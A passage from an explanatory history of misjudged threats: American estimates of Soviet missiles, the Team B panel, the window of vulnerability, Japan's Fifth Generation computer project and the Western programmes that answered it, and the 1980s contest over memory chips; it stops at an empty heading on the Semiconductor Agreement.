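After satellite evidence disproved the missile gap in 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies counted existing Soviet ICBMs well. But their forecasts for later years became much too low, as these figures from Garthoff show.

| Date of estimate | Projected for | ICBM launchers projected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
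| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The 1964 estimate gave the same range as the previous year's, but for mid-1970 instead of mid-1969. Even Air Force intelligence, which in 1961 had expected 1,450 launchers by 1966, now expected only 600 to 900 by 1970.

The estimators assumed that Moscow wanted just enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they judged, without dissent, that it would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs to do so.

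CIA's later history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, admits that the underestimate of ICBM launchers in the 1960s was about as large as the overestimate of the previous decade, though a far smaller percentage of the force. In launchers, the later error was sometimes larger. Allen Dulles's August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was about 300 too high, while the top of the 1964 forecast range was about 670 too low. As a ratio, the missile gap error was far worse. The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times the actual number, whereas the 1964 forecast was between 30 and 50 per cent of the actual number and looked much further ahead.

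The errors also differed in military importance. In 1961, a few hundred extra Soviet missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. By 1970, several hundred more Soviet launchers mattered much less because the United States had so many protected and submarine-based missiles.

### Wohlstetter's count

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter used forecasts of Soviet weapons that had proved too low to challenge a belief then common among critics of defence spending. They thought the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces and drove the arms race by arming itself against an imaginary threat. Wohlstetter was the RAND strategist who had warned in 1959 that American forces might not survive a first strike.

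He collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress from 1962 onwards, and kept the 51 that he could check by mid-1972. He preferred these reports to the intelligence estimates because the secretaries gave precise figures, used them to justify weapons programmes, and said that their high figures were above the highest in any national estimate. Each forecast had a low and a high end.

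| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose high end exceeded the actual number | Average middle of the range, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and the low end was never too high. Wohlstetter argued that even these percentages made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because each total included launchers that satellites had already photographed, either finished or still under construction. When he compared only the increases beyond those launchers, the middle forecast was a third of the true increase in ICBMs and about half of the true increase in submarine missiles.

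The 51 forecasts are not fully independent, because they cover four kinds of weapon in one decade and successive reports repeated much the same misjudgement. Even so, they show that the American government did not always overestimate Soviet weapons.

Wohlstetter thought the public embarrassment of the missile gap had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme, underestimating Soviet missiles. He also thought Americans had assumed that Moscow shared their own theory of deterrence. Many of them believed that threatening cities with about 200 missiles was enough to deter an attack. The Soviet force stood at roughly that number in 1964 and 1965, so it seemed natural to expect it to stop there. Garthoff, who disagreed with hard-liners about Soviet aims, gives much the same explanation.

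Wohlstetter added that the missile gap had concerned only ICBMs. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop after deploying 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. By March 1963 it had about 600, some 350 more than forecast, while the ICBM forecast for mid-1963 was about 260 to 360 too high. Analysts had made the same mistake with aircraft, expecting too many heavy bombers and too few medium ones. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, but Soviet planners faced American nuclear forces there, close to their own territory.

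### The replies

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, answered in The New York Review of Books in 1979. He said that intelligence projections give a median case and a worst case, that Soviet forces had seldom exceeded the worst case, and that alarmed officials had treated it as the probable one.

American estimates of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the 1960s were usually too low, even at the high end of their ranges. Wohlstetter found that the Soviet force exceeded the high end in 42 of his 51 cases. Kistiakowsky conceded that American intelligence had for several years significantly underestimated the building of Soviet ICBM silos.

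His argument was stronger on Soviet missile defences. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who sympathised with Wohlstetter, made the same point in a comment that *Foreign Policy* printed with Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. Nitze recalled a 1960s estimate that the Soviet Union would deploy some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The forecast was one reason the United States put several separately targeted warheads on each missile, an arrangement known as MIRV.

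Nitze still defended the estimate. Soviet engineers had tested an interceptor against both aircraft and missiles, and he believed that Moscow dropped the missile-defence role because the new American warheads would overwhelm it. If he was right, the American response helped make the forecast wrong. Kistiakowsky thought the threat had been imaginary from the start. By the late 1960s CIA experts had gradually concluded that the largest of the suspected Soviet systems was built to shoot down aircraft, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still insisted that it could stop missiles.

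Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control, objected in the same issue that Wohlstetter had counted only delivery vehicles. A missile's threat also depends on its accuracy and its warheads, and officials had overestimated these. In 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said that the Soviet Union could have accurate MIRVs as early as 1971 or 1972, but it first tested a MIRV in 1973. Halperin and Stone added that the Pentagon had declassified only the vehicle forecasts from the documents, and they requested the rest under the Freedom of Information Act.

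In their reply, they argued that Americans were generally slow to believe the Soviet Union could make a technical breakthrough such as the atomic bomb or Sputnik. Once it had, Americans were too quick to assume that it could easily mass-produce the weapon. When mass production came, it lasted longer than Americans expected. This pattern fits the atomic bomb and the ICBM well, and it means that an estimate's likely error depends on the stage a weapon has reached.

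Wohlstetter said that officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right". He did not claim that the United States always guessed low.

### Team B

The growth of the Soviet missile force, which the estimates had failed to predict, caused new alarm in the 1970s. Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the National Intelligence Estimates were too complacent. They proposed that a group of sceptics write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby refused as director of central intelligence, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The group became known as Team B, and the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led its panel on Soviet aims. Its main conclusions soon leaked to journalists.

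Garthoff compared its claims with the later record.

| Team B's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moscow would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| The agencies were wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile ICBMs | Moscow deployed none |
| Moscow might convert its SS-20 medium-range missiles into ICBMs | It converted none |
| Moscow would field a mobile defence against missiles | It did not |
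| The civilian economy did not hold back Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to | Leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not increase it for nine years |
| Within ten years Moscow might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly | By then Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

Team B also thought it ominous that nobody had found evidence of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound, but no such threat appeared. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger.

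He had publicly criticised this way of reading Soviet intentions at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. On the SS-16, Team B was closer to Soviet plans than his verdict suggests. In the mid-1970s Moscow intended to deploy about 260 of the missiles by 1985, according to Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. But Moscow found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in the SALT II arms talks. The agencies' forecast of a small programme was nearer to the outcome, even though Moscow had planned a larger one.

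### The window of vulnerability

The next argument depended mostly on missile accuracy. By the late 1970s American analysts commonly assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. The United States would lose the only weapons it had that could hit Soviet missile silos. It could still destroy Soviet cities, but the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in return, so a president might decide not to retaliate. Critics of arms control feared that Moscow could use this threat to coerce the United States in a crisis. They called the years from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability".

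Podvig tested the calculation against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. In 1974 the American agencies estimated that half the warheads from the first Soviet MIRVed missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. After Team B challenged them, they generally assumed about 400. The figure in Kataev's papers is 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy and Team B's influence increased the error.

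Improved versions of the missiles began flight tests in October 1977. American intelligence agencies estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners, working from the test results, expected 350 to 400 metres.

A warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends heavily on its accuracy. If a warhead must land within a distance R to destroy the silo, and half the warheads land within a radius C, the chance that a single warhead succeeds is roughly 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). In 1981 the agencies estimated that firing two warheads at each silo would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of them. If the true value of C was 400 metres rather than 250 metres, the same attack would have destroyed about 45 per cent. This rough calculation ignores missile failures. Podvig's calculation, which uses the actual warheads and missile numbers, indicates that even in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability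 estimated for the early 1980s.

The agencies also overestimated how well Soviet silos were protected. They believed silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or much more. In 1979 the strongest were built to withstand 1,500, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. According to a 1978 American estimate, about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, but Podvig puts the number available to retaliate at about 300.

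These figures were secret in Moscow, but American analysts had good reason to doubt the consequences that the theory predicted. Kistiakowsky pointed out in 1979 that fewer than a quarter of American strategic warheads were on Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Even after a successful attack on the silos, submarines and bombers could have devastated the Soviet Union. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. Two years later, American intelligence revised its estimate of the accuracy of one of the main Soviet missiles to about 390 metres, within the range given in Kataev's papers.

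### The particle beam

Team B also complained that the official estimate paid too little attention to Soviet work on particle beams. These weapons would fire a stream of electrons or protons at almost the speed of light to destroy an incoming warhead. Team B wrote that it would be "difficult to overestimate" the size of the Soviet effort, but Garthoff says Team B did overestimate it.

Major General George Keegan, who retired as head of Air Force intelligence soon afterwards, made the warning public. In May 1977 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was close to a beam weapon that could neutralise American missiles, and pointed to a heavily protected site near the Soviet nuclear test range in Kazakhstan. President Carter said there was no evidence of a major breakthrough. Physicists noted that the Earth's magnetic field would bend such a beam and air would scatter it.

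The site existed, and the Soviet Union did conduct research on beams. After the Cold War, Western visitors learned that the installation had tested nuclear rocket engines. American analysts had seen the buildings in satellite photographs but could not tell from them what the site was for.

### The germ weapons that satellites missed

During the same years, American intelligence missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons. It then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

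After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a workforce of tens of thousands. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

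In 1981, while it was underestimating the Soviet biological weapons programme, the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins over villages in South-East Asia. Independent scientists found that the yellow spots collected as evidence were mostly pollen, and concluded that they were bee droppings.

In 1960 the missile estimators argued that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles. They were wrong, but the same argument would have been right about germ weapons. A camera can find missile sites, but germ weapons can come from ordinary-looking laboratories, so an analyst learns very little from a photograph that shows nothing unusual.

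### The errors that nobody remembers

Garthoff lists nine mistaken American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s that caused no public argument. Five were too high: the early stock of nuclear weapons, submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and, late in the decade, military manpower. Four were too low: military spending, medium bombers, uranium and, early in the decade, manpower.

American estimates of Soviet military manpower were too low in the early 1950s and too high by 1960, because they barely changed while the Soviet forces grew and then shrank. Soviet strength rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to around 4 million by the late 1950s. Throughout the early and middle 1950s, American intelligence agencies put it between 4 and 4.5 million. When Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that he had 3.6 million men, the agencies had to accept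 that he was substantially correct and that their current figure was some 700,000 too high.

Five errors in one direction and four in the other suggest no strong bias, although a list of errors leaves out the estimates that were right. The agencies' first forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an operational ICBM, made between 1954 and early 1957, were close. Overestimates were more likely to become famous. A mistaken warning of a Soviet lead produced hearings, headlines and new weapons, and it became an embarrassment when the lead failed to appear. An underestimate usually led to a higher figure in the next year's secret estimate, unless the mistake became public, as it did when Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

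The bomber gap and the missile gap therefore show how a false alarm can happen, but finding out how often alarms are false would require a list of forecasts compiled without regard to how they turned out. Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts come closest, but they cover only four kinds of weapon, in a decade when the forecasters were still recovering from their most embarrassing overestimate.

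## Why did Japan's Fifth Generation computer project alarm Western governments?

The Soviet weapons in Wohlstetter's forecasts were secret, but the next alarm concerned a technology that an American ally described openly before building it. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign scientists to Tokyo and announced a ten-year programme to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason about knowledge as well as calculate. The first four generations were usually defined by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and, most recently, chips with many thousands of components.

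Nobody had built a fifth-generation computer yet, so any claim that Japan was ahead was a prediction about how its research would turn out. By early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes of their own.

### Computers that work by inference

MITI's new research centre, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), opened on 14 April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty researchers, all under 35, from eight electronics companies and two national laboratories for three years each.

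ICOT based its plans on logic programming. An ordinary program is a list of steps for the computer to carry out. A logic program is a list of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. In Prolog, a logic programming language that came from French and British research in the 1970s, a complete program can be three lines long:

```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, clara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
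```

The first two lines state that Anna is Ben's parent and that Ben is Clara's. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. If a user asks for Anna's grandchildren, the computer looks for a child of Anna and finds Ben, then looks for a child of Ben and finds Clara. The programmer never wrote that Anna is Clara's grandparent, or how to search for the answer.

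Engineers measure the speed of such a machine in logical inferences per second, where each use of a fact or rule counts as roughly one inference. The computer scientist Brian Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, reports that ICOT wanted a machine with one processor to make 30,000 inferences a second by December 1983, and a later machine with many parallel processors to eventually make a billion. A logic program does not have to fix the order of its steps, so different processors can in principle try different rules at once. Robert Kowalski, a founder of the field, argued in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that this gave logic programming more potential than other approaches to make use of parallel computers.

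MITI hoped to combine these machines with large stores of written knowledge so that computers could understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and give advice as an expert would.

### What Japan promised and what foreigners reported

Some of the exaggeration began in Tokyo. Tohru Moto-oka, the professor who chaired ICOT's main committee, wrote that the new systems' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being". Official documents also included promises of help for farming, energy management and an ageing society.

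The research was narrower. Kazunori Ueda, who worked on the project, writes in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) that its technical goal was to develop parallel inference, meaning ways to process knowledge on parallel computers. ICOT spent most of its effort on those machines and their software, and little on how people see, speak or reason.

In *Report*, an evaluation written for the project's end, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) quoted a summary of the project's goals that he had written ten years earlier. According to that summary, ICOT would build hardware and software for the main computer applications of the 1990s and do original research to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

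Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published the book that did most to spread the alarm, *The Fifth Generation*, in 1983. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In a magazine version, also called *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that even partial success would give Japan "a position of distant leadership in conducting the world's information business". They compared existing computers to bicycles and the Japanese ones to cars, and they wanted a national American programme in response. Feigenbaum would have been well placed to benefit, since he had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software.

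Their own description of ICOT is less frightening. When they visited in August 1982, they found forty people at long tables, with a couple of Apple II home computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They remarked that most American graduate students would turn up their noses at it.

Newspapers passed on the warning without such details. In May 1984 an article in New Zealand, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, said the project could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power if it succeeded. Gaines complained that much of the press also confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate MITI project to build a very fast conventional supercomputer. The supercomputer project threatened an established American market, whereas only a small group of specialists bought machines comparable to ICOT's.

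Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years, and that companies would match or double it. Akira Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the final investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. The dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen sharply in the meantime. At the exchange rate of late 1981, $450 million was about 100 billion yen, so the project received roughly half of what foreigners had expected the government alone to provide.

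### The doubters

John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and worked at the same university as Feigenbaum, assessed the Japanese programme in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1984), written for the magazine *Reason*. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programs was straightforward engineering, and he had little doubt that ICOT would manage it. Giving computers common sense was harder because it required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

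McCarthy also explained that the alarm had spread because Western scientists were using the project to spur on their colleagues and governments, with "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive. He did not think the United States should copy the plan. Apollo had succeeded because engineers could see the whole route to the Moon from the start and cut whatever did not help, but in AI nobody knew which research would matter. He preferred that researchers propose their own goals and compete for money.

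Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was harsher in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He recalled that two leading AI researchers had claimed in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

Both men had access to the same public information as Feigenbaum and McCorduck but made much better forecasts, so there was already good reason in 1983 to doubt that Japan would soon dominate computing.

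### Four responses

People found the alarm convincing partly because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips and were selling huge numbers of cars. The table lists what governments and companies then spent. The dollar values for Alvey and ESPRIT use the exchange rates of the time.

| Programme | Start | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | April 1982 | 54 billion yen ($417 million) in about ten years | government |
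| MCC (American companies) | September 1983 | $300 million in eight years | member companies |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million (about $530 million) in five years | government £200 million, industry £150 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | December 1983 | $1 billion in ten years | Defense Department |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | February 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (about $1.2 billion) in five years | half the Community, half the participants |

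Together the four responses cost about $3 billion, some seven times as much as the Japanese project.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a joint laboratory in Austin, Texas. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, heard of the Japanese plan and "got on the horn and started screaming" to company presidents. Partly because of him, William Norris of Control Data brought eighteen industry leaders together in Florida early in 1982. Nineteen companies had joined by the time MCC opened. Members paid for the research programmes that interested them and shared exclusive rights to the results for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the government had recently brought antitrust cases against both. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures. MCC's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down human common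 sense as rules that a computer could use. Cyc was still unfinished when it became a separate company ten years later.

Britain named its programme after John Alvey, a British Telecom engineer who led the committee that proposed it in 1982. Companies and universities worked together on chips, software, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers. The programme built lasting links between them but did not rescue the British computer industry. ICL, the country's main computer maker, had worked on a parallel machine as part of the programme. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the eight companies behind ICOT, bought 80 per cent of ICL.

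ESPRIT paid for joint research by companies and universities in different European countries. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says the Tokyo conference persuaded European governments that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research, and that this led to both ESPRIT and Alvey. He probably overstates the conference's influence on ESPRIT, because Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, was already trying to get Europe's largest electronics companies to cooperate before the conference.

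### Did Japan cause Strategic Computing?

The Strategic Computing programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon had created as ARPA after Sputnik. DARPA hired the historians Roland and Shiman to study the programme and later withdrew its funding, but they published their account anyway in *Strategic Computing* (2002). They trace the idea to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Congress and the Pentagon had constrained computer research in the 1970s, and Kahn thought that progress in chips, computer design and AI now justified a large new investment. He proposed this to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, by coincidence just as Japan announced its own plans.

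Successive drafts of the proposal gave different reasons for the same research:

- In September 1982 Kahn justified a six-year programme costing up to $730 million by competition with Japan. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".
- By May 1983 he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival.
- The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), came out that October and opened with "critical problems in defense". By then Cooper had insisted on a specific product for each service: a robot vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy.

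Congress cared most about Japan. Feigenbaum testified that the age of reasoning machines was inevitable. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior House Armed Services Committee staff member, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". DARPA had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that it was far behind the United States in AI and on the wrong path, but they still presented it as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument and had used it "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

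Cooper was speaking years afterwards, when everyone knew that the Fifth Generation had disappointed, so he may have exaggerated how clearly he saw this at the time. But the rival changed between drafts of the plan, which supports his account, because a plan written to meet a Japanese threat could not have dropped that threat so easily. Others were sincere in their fears, including Dertouzos and Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer.

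Kahn would probably have asked for more money even without the Japanese announcement, but Congress might have given him less or taken longer. Cooper's part in this meets even Rosenberg's narrow definition of threat inflation, which requires knowing exaggeration, because he repeated a warning he did not believe. Kennedy, by contrast, had repeated a forecast of Soviet missiles that the CIA believed.

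Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. The Army's robot vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In its first demonstration, in 1985, it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and DARPA abandoned it before the end of the decade. The programme did better with hardware, supporting the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. By the early 1990s DARPA had turned the remaining work into a programme for high-performance computing.

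### What ICOT built by 1992

ICOT had met much of its engineering goal by 1992. About 100 young engineers took part, according to Ishikawa. They built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. Researchers used the machines to compare protein sequences and reason about legal cases, and one program settled open questions in abstract algebra.

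Almost nobody bought the technology, and MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The machines could not hold a conversation or understand pictures, although the 1981 announcement had promised both.

One reason was the rapid improvement of ordinary processors. ICOT designed special hardware for inference, while companies that sold ordinary chips in huge numbers could afford to redesign them constantly. If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, a special machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in about five years, and its designers may spend half that time building it. Better software also helped ordinary computers catch up. In 1983 David Warren of the American research institute SRI, who had discussed the Japanese plans in *A view of the fifth generation and its impact* (1982), designed an efficient set of basic instructions for Prolog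 that programmers could use to make the language run fast on standard machines.

Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's best-known operating system, saw this danger in the American programme. In a December 1984 Pentagon advisory report, he recommended developing powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing neither anticipated that trend nor led it.

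Kahn described the main difficulty with the parallel design in his draft of May 1983. In a large arithmetic problem, such as a weather forecast, programmers can divide the work among processors in advance. But when a computer reasons with symbols, the tasks become known only as the program runs, so the computer must keep dividing the work as it goes.

Prolog also tries one rule after another and goes back when a rule fails, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. From 1985 ICOT used a language designed by Ueda in which the computer commits to one rule as soon as a preliminary test succeeds. This worked well in parallel, but the computer no longer searched automatically for every answer, which had been one of the main attractions of logic programming, and programmers had to write the search themselves.

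Faster inference would not have supplied the knowledge these programs lacked. The three-line program above can find grandparents, but it lacks the facts that parents are older than their children and that people die. Someone has to write each such fact by hand, and rules that work separately often conflict when combined by the thousand. Expert systems could succeed in a narrow field, such as diagnosing a few diseases, because specialists could state most of what mattered there. Speech, vision and ordinary conversation depend on far more knowledge than anyone managed to write down, and most later progress came from programs that learned from large amounts of data.

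### The case for the project

Some evaluators thought the Fifth Generation had succeeded in other ways. Treleaven praised ICOT for gathering research from around the world and passing it quickly to Japanese companies. He also valued its original plan as a road map for researchers, and wrote that its effect on the organisation of European research "cannot be over emphasized". He said his own college in London now worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

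Treleaven and Shapiro were sympathetic judges because both worked on the kinds of computing that ICOT had made fashionable. Japanese executives made a more modest case to The New York Times, saying that such projects could be worthwhile even without useful products, and that this one had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. By then MITI was already starting another computing programme, Real World Computing.

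## Was Japan taking over American high technology in the 1980s?

Japan's reasoning computers never found a market, but in the same decade Japanese companies took most of the world's memory-chip sales from American firms. The chips were DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM is almost perfectly interchangeable with another's of the same capacity, so buyers choose by price and reliability.

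The table shows shares of the world market. The memory-chip figures come from Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), and the others come from the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987). Irwin is an economist who worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87. The board is a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, and its figures for 1986 are estimates.

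| What the figures count | Year | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAMs) | 1978 | 70% | under 30% |
| | 1986 | 20% | 75% |
| All chips sold on the open market | 1975 | nearly 60% | 20% |
| | 1986 | under 45% | just over 45% |
| All chips, including those that firms made for their own products | 1975 | 67% | 25% |
| | 1986 | 50% | 39% |

IBM made more chips than any other company in the world but used them in its own machines. The United States still led in chip production in 1986 if IBM and similar firms are counted.

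Japanese companies won the memory market largely by investing more. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, against 16 per cent for American firms. American firms cut back in the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it returned, so by 1979 Japanese firms had 40 per cent of the market for the 16K chip, which held about 16,000 bits. Japanese firms kept investing through the next recession and had 70 per cent of the market for 64K chips by the end of 1981. Their chips were also better. Hewlett-Packard reported that year finding far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones.

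The American industry blamed the Japanese government, but Irwin judges that its formal support was "modest at best". The Japanese government's main chip programme cost $200 million over four years. In 1986 the American government spent ten times as much on chip research as the Japanese government did, though mostly for defence.

Twelve American companies had made 16K memory chips, or DRAMs. In 1985 the computer market slowed, and the price of a 256K chip fell to $3, from $31 in early 1984. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, and Mostek's owner closed it. Only Texas Instruments and a small company, Micron Technology, still sold them on the open market. Japan's lead in memory chips was therefore real, and people disagreed mainly about what it would lead to.

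### The Pentagon's chain of reasoning

A Defense Science Board task force led by Norman Augustine, an executive at the defence company Martin Marietta, made the security argument in February 1987. American forces relied on better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces, and those weapons needed better electronics, which needed better chips. Leadership in chips depended on high-volume manufacturing, which only the commercial market could support, and American firms were losing that market. The task force warned that if the trends continued, American forces would "within the next decade" depend on foreign technology for critical capabilities.

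The board had less evidence that this was already happening. In ten Air Force space systems, about 3 per cent of chip types were foreign. The board put the foreign share of chips in the newest weapons at as much as "several tens of percent", but this included chips that had only been packaged and tested abroad. It admitted that dependence was considerably lower than many industry experts had projected. But even a few foreign parts could matter. One government study found sixteen in a single air-to-air missile and concluded that losing them would stop production for up to 18 months.

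Since Japan was an ally, the board worried that supplies might fail in wartime, or that the Soviet Union might obtain the technology more easily from factories overseas. It asked the Pentagon for about $200 million a year for a manufacturing institute that chip companies would share. Together with its other proposals, this would have cost nearly $2 billion over five years. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, Brian McCarten of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, agreed that the danger was real but argued that the Pentagon was the wrong agency to rescue the industry. The board had noted that the armed forces bought less than a tenth of what the American industry sold on the open market.

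### Fairchild and the supercomputers

In October 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild Semiconductor, the company whose former engineers had founded Intel. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. The sale would only have replaced one foreign owner with another, because Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil-services company. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild instead, a deal that Dataquest's *1987-1988 SUIS Newsletter Index* (1988) lists under September 1987. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

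Fairchild also supplied chips for American supercomputers, which governments used to design weapons and break codes. Cray Research and Control Data dominated the supercomputer market, but Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had recently entered it. Miller (1985) wrote in *Fifth Generation Supercomputers* that Japan could overtake the American industry and "dominate the most advanced segment of the world computer market of the 1990's". The supercomputer market was small, with sales of about $600 million in 1985, or perhaps 60 machines.

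American officials complained that Japanese public bodies hardly ever bought American supercomputers. In 1987 MIT dropped a plan to acquire an NEC supercomputer after the Commerce Department warned that the machine might face import duties.

Miller's forecast was partly right. Japanese machines were the fastest in the world for much of the mid-1990s, and again from 2002 to 2004. But most buyers turned to computers built from large numbers of ordinary microprocessors, mainly of American design, and Japan never dominated the market.

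### High-definition television

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, had been developing high-definition television since the 1960s. In the late 1980s American electronics companies warned that the new sets would need so many chips that the country making them would dominate chips and then computers. In 1989 their trade association asked for $1.35 billion in federal grants, loans and guarantees. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the sets would account for too little of the demand for chips to have that effect, and the administration of George H. W. Bush refused the money.

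In 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed an all-digital system for high-definition television. NHK began daily broadcasts the following year, but its system was partly analogue and soon became obsolete. As the industry had predicted, American companies made very few of the sets that eventually sold, but American chip and computer companies prospered anyway.

### The Semiconductor Agreement

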